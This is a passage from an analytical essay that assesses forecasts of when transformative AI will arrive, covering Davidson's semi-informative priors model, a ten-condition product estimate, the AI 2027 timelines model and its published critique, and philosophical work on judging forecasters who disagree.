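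With f = 1/300, b is 299. For a forecast made in 2020, n is 64 and m is 16, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent. For one made at the end of 2026, n is 70 and m is 10, so the probability is 10/379, or 2.6 percent.

Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with four kinds of past or planned achievement. The comparison he finds most informative is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven successes of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for people remembering successes better than failures. The table applies the formula to the values he considers.

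| Comparison | First-year chance | AGI by 2036, from 2020 | AGI by 2036, from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020, upper limit | 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society, upper limit | 1/130 | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
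| Ambitious technology, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Ambitious technology, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Davidson caps the first-year chance at 1/100 as a check on the whole approach. If scientific fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, a higher chance for each would imply that the world should expect a new one every couple of decades or faster, which he thinks is too often. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three.

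Reaching ten percent from 2020 required an f of about 1/81, which is within the range Davidson thought defensible. Reaching it from the end of 2026 requires an f of about 1/21, and he finds anything above 1/50 hard to justify. So no value of f that he would defend now supports the ten percent floor when the model counts only calendar years. Even Laplace's value for f, 50 percent, would give only a 12 percent probability for the remaining ten years.

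The formula also shows why a very low forecast has to come mainly from a low initial probability. If f is 1/1000, 64 years without success reduce the yearly chance only to 1/1064.

The starting date also matters if a forecaster goes back far enough. If every year since 5000 BC counts as a full attempt to automate work, an f of 1/300 gives a probability of 0.2 percent by 2036. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the probability is around 3 percent.

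### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's second version counts an attempt each time the total researcher-years spent on AI grow by 1 percent. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much research AGI will take, and a hundred extra researchers make a much bigger difference in a small field than in a large one.

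He links this version to the first by comparing AI's growth with that of an ordinary field. The effective number of researchers in American R&D rose by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014. AI seemed to be growing at about 11 percent a year, judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers. At that rate, each calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.6 ordinary years of attempts. Multiplying both n and m by 2.6 in the formula, with f still at 1/300, raises the probability from 4 to 8 percent. The probability rises less than 2.6-fold because the number of past failures is also multiplied.

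The growth of AI research can be measured, but estimates differ. The sources Davidson consulted put it anywhere from 3 to 21 percent a year, which gives probabilities from 3 to 11 percent. If he had compared AI with fast-growing fields instead of American research as a whole, the central figure would have been 5 percent.

The third version counts each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. This requires an exchange rate between computation and research. Davidson based his on an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

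He also had to forecast spending. This version gave 7 percent if the most expensive training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and about 12 or 13 percent if it cost $100 billion. He then averaged these results with estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime or in the whole of evolution. Some of those estimates start counting only when computers became powerful enough to run something like a brain, so they are based on few failures. The average for the computation version was 15 percent.

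Davidson gave each of the three versions of his model 30 percent of the initial weight and put the other 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 likely, since AGI had not arrived. The resulting probability was 7.5 percent, which he rounds to 8. He published each part, so readers can see that the estimate falls below 10 percent only because of the weights. Someone who thinks computation drives AI progress, and gives that version all the weight, would get a high probability from the same report.

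### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy published three academic reviews of the model. One reviewer called it the most serious attempt to date to estimate when AGI will arrive, but would not have bet money on the conclusions. The reviewer objected to using a single probability because it does not distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin about which nothing is known. The reviewer also predicted that ten clever people would think of factors Davidson had left out, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Davidson agreed that his result was one perspective and not a comprehensive analysis.

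In a second review, two philosophers complained that a figure with a decimal place gave a false impression of precision when so many inputs were subjective. They wanted a wider range than 1 to 18 percent.

The third reviewer, an economist, raised the objection that matters most for the ten percent claim. In Davidson's basic model, the yearly chance of AGI arriving is highest at the start and then falls. If the real chance is concentrated around some later period, the model will be most wrong about the earliest dates. The reviewer would therefore trust such a simple model more for a median than for a low percentile, such as the date by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving.

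Davidson partly concedes this. He lists it as a weakness that the model's near-term probabilities are too high, because it takes no account of how far the AI systems of 2020 were from AGI. But he also tested what happens if AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success in the early decades much less likely. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same and compared the results:

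| Achievements needed | Basic first-year chance of 1/1000 | Basic first-year chance of 1/300 | Basic first-year chance of 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5% | 4.2% | 12% |
| Two | 2.1% | 5.4% | 14% |
| A hundred | 2.9% | 6.9% | 15% |

The probabilities for 2036 went up because some of the probability the basic model had assigned to the 1950s and 1960s moved to later decades. This is a reasonable answer to the economist, but it depends on not knowing how many of the achievements are complete. A reader who was sure in 2020 that several were still missing would have wanted a lower probability.

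A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the model, objects more bluntly that a "first trial" of AI research is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability, so the model is useless. It is indeed strange to assign odds to the first year of a research field. But an f of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25 percent chance that a field like AI succeeds in its first hundred years, as the formula shows with n at 0 and m at 100. People can argue about that figure using the history of other fields, but they cannot measure it, so the model's most important input remains at the first level of the criterion.

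### Ten steps to less than 1 percent

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten conditions that must all hold for it to exist by 2043, and multiply the probabilities of those conditions to get their estimate.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
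| AI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry develops and mass-produces cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry greatly expands the supply of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
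| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.4% |

Only the 16 percent for cost looks extreme among the ten numbers, yet their product is 0.4 percent. The product of many probabilities is very sensitive to small changes in them. Ten steps at 60 percent each give 0.6 percent, while ten at 80 percent give 10.7 percent. A forecaster who gives every step a probability a third higher therefore gets a result about eighteen times as high.

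Critics object that people who break an event into many steps tend to underestimate its probability. One reason is that the steps are related. Suppose each of ten steps has a 60 percent chance of success on its own. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6 percent, but if they always succeed or fail together, it is 60 percent. Epoch AI notes a similar problem in the model of whole brain emulation, which treats advances in brain scanning and neuroscience as independent although better scanners would probably help neuroscientists.

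Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each of their numbers is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the formal objection fails. They also invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and predicted that few would get above ten percent.

Forecasters still may not be able to estimate such conditions well. By the fifth step, the forecaster has to imagine a world that already has AI able to learn any job faster than people and do it for less than $25 an hour, along with cheap robots for physical work. Companies in that world would have an enormous incentive to build chip factories and power stations, and could use the robots to build them. A forecaster who thought about today's chip industry and forgot the first four steps could easily arrive at a 46 percent chance of a sufficient expansion, though that figure may still be right,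 since factories take years to build.

The estimate also depends heavily on how the AI being forecast is defined. Karnofsky's forecasts concern an AI system that could transform science, which might not require mass-produced robots or a vast expansion of chip supply. Removing those two steps raises the product to 1.4 percent, and removing the cost limit as well raises it to 9 percent. Removing the cost limit may be too generous, because AI that costs far more than a scientist would transform little. These figures are for 2043, and those for 2036 would be lower.

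Dividing AGI into parts raised Davidson's estimate but led Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to a tiny one. Davidson fixed the overall chance for the first century and did not say how many parts were complete, so his model allowed for the possibility that only one was left. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated all ten conditions as still open and estimated the chance of each one separately. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many of the necessary steps AI has already taken, which people can investigate.

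### The model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside its scenario in April 2025. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the programming in AI research far faster and more cheaply than people can. A superhuman coder would fall short of transformative AI, but in the scenario it quickly leads to it.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's measurements. It starts with tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which the best AI at the time could complete 80 percent of the time, and assumes that the first doubling of this length takes about four and a half months. The forecaster also has to decide how long a task must be before an AI that can do it counts as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.

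Each of them put about 40 percent of the probability on a constant doubling time and about 40 percent on a curve in which every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With the faster curve, the total time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So on this curve, AI can do tasks of any length within four years, whatever length it starts from. The next table gives the time from the start of the forecast to each threshold. It leaves out two adjustments in the full model, which adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and speeds up progress to account for AI's help with research.

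| Threshold | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | about 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | about 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is eighty times as long as Jurkovic's. This delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months with the faster curve. The choice of curve matters more than most other inputs.

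In mid-2025, a computational physicist who had read through the code published a long critique, much of it about this curve, and found little reason to prefer it. One of the team's arguments was that going from tasks of a week to tasks of a year may be easier than going from an hour to a week, because long tasks don't require many extra skills. Nobody had tested this on AI. The past data didn't show which curve was right either. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well, but one reached infinitely long tasks by 2030, while the other reached tasks of only a few months.

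A reader changed the forecast's starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely year for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035. The starting length was one of the few inputs taken directly from a measurement, yet it hardly affected the answer in many of the simulations.

The model's second and preferred method started from the date at which AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The published explanation included a curve fitted to past scores, which put this date between early 2026 and early 2027. The physicist found that the code did not use the curve. Each forecaster had entered a range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the curve had informed these ranges and agreed to explain this better.

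The team thanked the physicist, paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and corrected several of them. It denied that the errors undermined its main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland conceded that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, but argued that nobody can forecast AGI by extending trends alone. The team also asked what people should use instead, since it considered its model the best available. The physicist declined to offer another model and recommended plans that would work under many timelines.

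A model can be the best available without being good, and fourteen or so parameters are too many for eleven data points. But the physicist's own comparison gives some support to early dates. Extending METR's original trend, with a constant doubling time of about seven months, reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. So the forecast can put a superhuman coder before the end of 2036 without an accelerating curve, provided progress continues. Another of the physicist's curves levels off and never reaches either threshold.

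Lifland had already revised the model before the critique appeared. The new version allowed for uncertainty about how much faster each doubling gets, and its median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about two years later than before. In December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which lets readers change the inputs on a website. When one reader assumed that each doubling was no easier than the last, the date for an AI that can automate coding moved to 2042. Readers could now find the assumption that mattered most without the code or any training in modelling.

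### What later evidence has checked

Some of the inputs to these three forecasts have since met the third level of the criterion, because events have confirmed or contradicted them.

| Input | What the forecasters assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2025 | Davidson's estimate for 2036 falls from 8 to 4.6 percent if it has not arrived | It had not arrived |
| Cost of the largest training run | Davidson's cautious case was $100 million by 2036 | GPT-4 passed this by 2023 |
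| Initial doubling time of task length | *AI 2027* used about 4.5 months | About four months since mid-2024, on METR's 50 percent measure |
| War, regulation, pandemics and depressions | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 38 percent chance that none of these, nor a delay caused by AI, would derail progress by 2043 | None has derailed it so far |

The first two results push Davidson's estimate in opposite directions. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so AI companies passed the cautious figure thirteen years early. If Davidson had used only his higher spending forecast of $100 billion, the computation version would have given 20 percent instead of 15. That version is one of three, so the plain average would have risen by less than two percentage points. Adding that to the 4.6 percent gives a total well below 10 percent.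 This correction is rough because it leaves out the extra attempts that failed between 2020 and 2026.

The result for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders changes even less. If the risk of derailment is the same every year, three and a half years without derailment raise their overall probability from 0.4 to just under 0.5 percent. For *AI 2027*, the starting pace was about right, which supports one input and the trend it came from.

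Nobody has checked the inputs that contribute most to the differences between the forecasts. Davidson's forecast depends on how likely a new field was to succeed in 1956, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' depends on what would happen in a world that already had cheap AI workers. No measurement before the outcome is likely to settle either question. METR can, however, measure the shape of the *AI 2027* curve in principle. After sixteen months, tasks are about three hours long on the constant curve and about four and a half on the accelerating curve, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After thirty months, in the autumn of 2027, they should be about 25 hours and about 340 hours long, but someone would have to build much longer tasks than METR now has to measure that difference.

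Requiring explicit assumptions doesn't support the universal claim. The requirement would admit Davidson's 8 percent and the estimate of less than 1 percent along with *AI 2027*, and it would exclude most surveys and personal judgments, the source of many of the higher figures. The criterion is more useful for deciding how much weight to give each forecast. A forecast earns some additional weight when an important input turns out to be right, and a reader who rejects one input can replace it and keep the rest of the method.

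## Transparent reasoning

Explicit assumptions let a reader recalculate a forecast. Transparent reasoning also gives the reasons for those assumptions, which helps the reader decide how far to believe the result. The model behind *AI 2027* had explicit inputs, for example, but its published explanation left out the fact that the forecasters had entered some date ranges by hand. A forecaster without a model can still say which evidence mattered most, what they never looked into, and what news would halve their estimate.

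### What transparent reasoning asks for

In Open Philanthropy's December 2017 guidance on transparent reasoning, Luke Muehlhauser starts from the question of how much an analysis should change its reader's mind. He recommends that writers open with a summary that links each point to the fuller argument, identify the most important considerations, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. He lists seventeen kinds of support, from careful study of research the writer is qualified to assess to a source the writer can't remember but trusted at the time. Writers should also say what could change their minds.

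The opening summary is important for transparent reasoning. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, describes an ideal mathematical paper whose abstract and introduction make the assumptions and conclusions clear, so that a reader who trusts the authors not to make errors can stop there. Other papers scatter their key assumptions, and readers have to search for them.

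Muehlhauser's first example of stating confidence well is Karnofsky's original ten percent claim, with its two levels of robustness. Another is a passage whose author admits that the view rests on many undocumented conversations and will probably not convince readers. Muehlhauser advises writers who can't share their reasons to say so. By this standard, Karnofsky was transparent in 2016 even though nobody outside those conversations could check his reasons. He usefully told readers how little evidence he had given them, but this gave them no new reason to believe the ten percent figure.

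Muehlhauser also discloses the order in which he worked. For a report on which animals are conscious, he compared species on four factors in a table. He tells readers that he chose his probabilities by intuition, thought about what might have influenced him, and then filled in the table. Without that note, most readers would have assumed that he calculated the probabilities from the four factors. With any timeline model that has adjustable inputs, a forecaster can similarly change the inputs until the output matches a hunch, and few forecasters say whether they did this.

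### Reasons that citizens can assess

Narayanan and Kapoor want more than candour, and their grounds are political. Someone who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because others can take the odds or leave them. A government that acts on a forecast imposes costs on people who may not believe it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue from four premises that governments should not rely on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI:

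- A liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and they need the forecaster to supply the explanation.
- A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by personal judgment.
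- Induction and deduction both fail here. Car insurers have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can combine thousands of observed small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases, and nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and governments will develop.
- Judgment alone gives only a guess, or what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record might make up for missing reasons elsewhere, but they think no record can show skill at predicting such rare events.

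These premises are about extinction, and they don't all apply equally well to the date of transformative AI.

Whether the legitimacy premise applies depends on who uses the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object when companies and other private decision-makers rely on such numbers, and Open Philanthropy wanted Karnofsky's estimate to guide its grants. A government that cited the ten percent floor to stop companies from releasing AI models openly would owe those companies a better explanation. For milder policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a forecast need not satisfy every reasonable person.

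The premise that AI lacks comparable past cases is weaker for timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor reject comparisons with the industrial revolution because that history provides no evidence about whether people can develop superintelligent AI or will lose control of it. The question of control is irrelevant to when transformative AI arrives. People have also tried to build many ambitious technologies before, which gives Davidson's model real but loose comparisons, and forecasters can extend the trend in METR's measurements. The critics themselves say that the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree.

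The premise about theory applies fully here. Their example of a poor substitute for theory is the assumption that advanced AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and the biological anchors method starts from that assumption.

Judgment looks somewhat better for timelines than for extinction, because experts and superforecasters disagreed less about timelines. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 percent chance, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent. On the tournament's two questions about advanced AI, the experts' implied figures for 2036 were about twice the superforecasters' on one and 3.5 times on the other. This comparison is rough because the expert groups were not identical across the questions. Forecasters can't avoid judgment altogether, because no model can calculate the probability that the model itself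 is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept much of this. They write that if they could take Metaculus's 96 percent forecast for human-machine parity at face value, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority. So they don't reject crowd judgment as such, and for AI milestones they accept a good track record in place of some of the missing reasons.

They still ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind a number, and they praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' arguments in detail. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only researchers' combined answers. This rule would remove the survey from Karnofsky's table, and without the survey the average can fall below the floor.

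### Numbers, words and ignorance

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "highly likely" meant to them, their answers differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an unquantified forecast when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. In the slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold with "Over decades". Someone who gives transformative AI a 5 percent chance by 2036 could give the same answer as someone who gives it 20 percent. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether Narayanan rejects the ten percent floor, and nobody will be able to score it in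 2036.

Numbers also make some mistakes easier to find. One defender of forecasting imagines a sceptic who gives an AI catastrophe a one in a million chance and a major AI-enabled cyberattack a 1 percent chance. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after it makes the overall chance of catastrophe at least one in a hundred thousand, ten times the sceptic's original figure. The error would have been invisible if the sceptic had said only "extremely unlikely" and "more worried".

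Readers can't tell from a single number how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes two measures that show this, Belief and Plausibility. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief in rolling a star is one in six, because you have seen one side with a star. Its Plausibility is four in six, because only the two blank sides count against it. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is one in three.

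Lohn divides an expert's view into evidence for an outcome, evidence against it, and ignorance, which together add up to 100 percent. The probability is the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against combined. Plausibility is everything except the evidence against. Lohn writes about catastrophes, but the method works just as well for the ten percent floor:

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
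|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| AI by 2036, forecaster who thinks the evidence is complete | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| AI by 2036, forecaster who thinks almost nothing is known | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% | 91% |

Both forecasters in the table accept the floor, but the first thinks transformative AI by 2036 is barely plausible, while the second has hardly any evidence against it. The second, who knows little, should change the estimate much more when new evidence arrives. Karnofsky informally tried to convey something similar in 2016 with two levels of robustness.

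Lohn's measures are less helpful for combining opinions. In one of the brief's examples, two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula. An analyst could therefore get a combined figure above or below ten percent from the same two experts without learning anything new about AI. Lohn acknowledges that the methods sometimes give paradoxical results and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. He makes the modest and sensible recommendation that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

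### Following the argument or trusting the arguer

Most readers can't check the technical parts of a forecast, however clearly the forecaster explains them. Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can still help a novice. In direct justification, the novice gains good reason to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the novice watches how two experts argue, infers that one knows more, and concludes that this expert is probably right.

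Even a novice who can't judge the answers can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves the strongest ones unanswered. Goldman considers this reasonable but inconclusive evidence that the first expert knows more. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. He adds that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts.

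*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared about 6,600 written explanations of forecasts by 500 of the most accurate forecasters in its data with about 6,000 by 500 of the least accurate. The accurate forecasters usually wrote more, and their writing was harder to read. A novice who preferred the clearest writer might therefore choose the worse forecaster.

The length of an explanation is not a dependable sign of an accurate forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses data from the last season of the ACE tournament, a geopolitical forecasting contest sponsored by American intelligence. Participants rated the usefulness of selected explanations written by others, without seeing the accompanying probabilities. The 5,190 rated explanations in the analysis were much longer than those in the study's main sample, but the forecasts attached to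 them were almost exactly as accurate. People can therefore write much more without forecasting any better, and a language model can now write a long, orderly case for any number. The comparison doesn't show whether the highest-rated explanations came with better forecasts.

Transparent reasoning should count toward a forecasting method's credibility mainly when it lets someone check the argument. A polished explanation that nobody has checked is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

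### What the reviewers and the red team found

Readers who can't check an argument themselves can look at what specialists found when they checked it. The reviews of Open Philanthropy's reports were more critical than Karnofsky conveyed. He added that none of the reviewers' disagreements seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus, but that standard is easy to meet on a subject with no field of experts.

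Reviewers disagreed most sharply about Davidson's other report, on whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Three academic economists reviewed the final version: one thought such growth very unlikely, another put its probability at "Like 0% low", and the third accepted that it was possible but doubted that it could last. Two other reviewers, including Ege Erdil, found little to dispute. A critic of Open Philanthropy argued that anyone who agreed with the negative reviews would not use the reports as Karnofsky did. The critic also asked why those reviews had not more strongly influenced the Future Fund, another grant-maker, which was running a contest for challenges to its views on AI.

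Davidson had published a reply to each review. He also defended the process, saying it replaced the fear of having missed something big with an understanding of why some experts disagree. That is a benefit, and the published exchanges are what Goldman's novice needs. But a reader who saw only Karnofsky's summary would not have learned that two of the three economists thought explosive growth very unlikely. Karnofsky linked to the reviews, but few readers follow every link.

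*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects responses to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One table lists each reviewer's probabilities and main objections, so readers can see how far the reviewers' estimates differ and why. Good Judgment later added forecasts from 21 superforecasters.

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, which two outsiders wrote for a competition, found Karnofsky's estimate reasonable but recommended that he define transformative AI more clearly and explain how much weight he gave each source.

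Their calculations show why the missing weights mattered. Even their charitable reconstruction did not always reach the minimum probability for 2036. For 2060, every curve they fitted gave 42 percent or less, while Karnofsky had said about 50. They attributed part of the difference to the limits of their curves and still judged his figure reasonable. Without his weights, nobody could tell whether he had trusted one source more than they did or had relied on something outside the table.

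The authors listed the expert reviewers' positions and judged the reviewers credible instead of examining the arguments in their reviews. They also listed economists as reviewers of *Semi-informative priors* when those economists had reviewed the growth report. The list is still useful. Of the seven people who reviewed biological anchors, one worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, one had a grant for AI safety research, one worked on Google DeepMind's safety team and one was a visiting researcher at Anthropic. Biological anchors, the report with the highest model-based figure for 2036, therefore got most of its reviews from people close to the short-timelines community.

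The exercise made Karnofsky's piece more transparent. An earlier draft included the point that nobody had reviewed the report on past AI hype, and he then added a footnote saying so. In an older essay, *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, he wrote that after nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he could think of hardly any cases where a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed his organisation's views. Outsiders can do better when they have something specific to test, such as the *AI 2027* model, in which a physicist found errors.

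### An accurate group and a detailed report

Samotsvety is a hard case for this criterion because its forecasters have an excellent record but give few reasons for their forecasts. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, its members held the top four places on the forecasting site INFER in September 2022. One of them had a Brier score of 0.185 on another site, where the median was 0.275.

Samotsvety (2023) reported that in January 2023, eight of its forecasters gave AGI an average 31 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and 63 percent by 2050. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it is about 40 percent for 2036. AGI here meant a system that could pass as human under hostile questioning when compared with a person who has broad general knowledge and access to experts.

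The group published all eight forecasters' numbers, warned that its record came mostly from questions that resolve within a year, and noted that members who care about AI might have been more likely to take part. But it identified the forecasters only by number, so readers can't match a forecast to anyone's record. They also can't learn why one forecaster gave 40 percent for 2030 and another gave 20 percent.

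Samotsvety also gave only a thin explanation of why its forecast had changed. A few months earlier, the group had given AGI a 32 percent chance by late 2042. It called this "a bit lower" than the new forecast, which implied about 50 percent by then. The group attributed the change to more time for thought, experience with the latest AI systems, and news such as Microsoft's talks about investing more in OpenAI. It also said it now relied less on general priors and more on thinking through AI progress year by year. It did not say how much each factor had contributed.

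Davidson's report on AGI has almost no track record, but he explains why he chose each input, says which inputs matter most, and answers his reviewers.

Strictly requiring reasons would exclude Samotsvety's 40 percent forecast and keep Davidson's 8 percent, while strictly requiring a track record would do the reverse. Either rule would discard useful information. Several of Samotsvety's forecasters had considered priors like Davidson's and still gave them substantial weight, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. If Davidson's figure is now about 6 percent, giving Samotsvety's about 12 percent of the weight is enough to bring the weighted average to 10 percent. Someone who rejects an average that high on this evidence would have to take the strong but defensible view that a good record on one-year questions is worth almost nothing for forecasting 2036.

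The lack of reasons matters more as a forecast ages. A reader can update Davidson's figure by changing the inputs. Samotsvety's forecasters named only one event that would clearly change their forecast, a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan. They did not say how much progress they had expected by now, so a reader can't tell whether the past four years should have raised or lowered their 40 percent.

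## Whether excluding low-probability methods is circular

Excluding methods because they give low probabilities guarantees that every remaining method gives a high one, whatever is happening in AI. Of the five models that Epoch AI weighed in 2023, only biological anchors gives at least ten percent for 2036. Dropping the other four for giving less would make it true that every remaining model gives at least ten percent. The same reasoning could support the claim that every model gives less than ten percent, if biological anchors were dropped instead.

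Excluding methods because of their answers also distorts the average. Suppose ten methods give probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 24 percent, which average 8 percent. Excluding the seven below 10 percent raises the average to 17 percent without any new evidence about AI.

Excluding a method is circular if someone rejects it because of its conclusion, or by a test that presupposes the conclusion is wrong. Hardly anyone would defend this openly, but a subtler version is tempting. A forecaster sees that a method gives a probability of 3 percent, reflects that AI can now do a day's programming work, and decides that 3 percent is far too low, so the method must be flawed. That may be a good reason, but the forecaster has judged the method by comparing its answer with one already reached. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over when people may reason this way about those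 who disagree with them.

### Judging a dissenter without assuming you are right

The philosopher David Christensen defends a principle he calls Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). When you judge how far to trust someone who disagrees with you about a claim, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own view. Otherwise you could argue that the claim is true, so anyone who denies it is wrong, so their denial gives you no reason to doubt it. A person with no training could dismiss a whole field of experts this way.

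In his main example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each share is $43 and the other calculates $45, and neither is tired or drunk. Even opponents of Independence usually agree that both friends should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

Avoiding circularity requires setting aside the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself. The friend who got $43 might argue that $45 can't be right because each share came to $42.87 before rounding. That argument never mentions $43, but it relies on a step in the same calculation. Similarly, someone who expects transformative AI by 2032 because they think AI will soon automate AI research might reject a 5 percent forecast on the grounds that its author fails to see this. The critic hasn't mentioned a date, but has used a premise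 that the other forecaster probably disputes.

Independence covers only how to judge the dissenter, so Christensen considers two rules for how far to change your mind. Under the first, you must move towards the dissenter unless you have independent reason to think you are more reliable. Under the second, which he prefers, you must move only as far as you have independent reason to think the dissenter is about as reliable as you are. He imagines a man in a foil hat who has seen Elvis in his waffle and says that only people in foil hats can think straight. If you set aside every belief the man disputes, you have almost no evidence left that you are more reliable, but also almost none that he is reliable at all.

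Under Christensen's preferred rule, a forecasting method's influence depends on positive reasons to trust it, such as a good record or inputs that people have checked. An unsupported number can get very little weight without circularity, whether the number is high or low.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga explains what goes wrong if you favour your own view. You and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a long series of horse races and independently decide who won each one, without being told the results. Suppose that whenever you disagreed, you could reasonably be 70 percent confident that you were right. If the disagreements were independent, then after twenty of them you would be 95 percent confident that you had been right more often than your friend in those races. After a hundred, you would be almost certain. You would have concluded that you were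 the better judge just by comparing your friend's opinions with your own.

Philosophers call it bootstrapping when you conclude that you are a better judge than someone else because they disagree with you. Elga considers this absurd even if you really are the better judge. He concludes that you should give the opinion of someone you consider an equal the same weight as your own.

A forecaster is bootstrapping if they trust an economist less each time the economist doubts that AI will spread quickly, speed up research or cause explosive growth. The economist soon seems to have a terrible record, though none of those questions has resolved. The superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks are different, because the benchmark questions have resolved.

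### What the evidence supports

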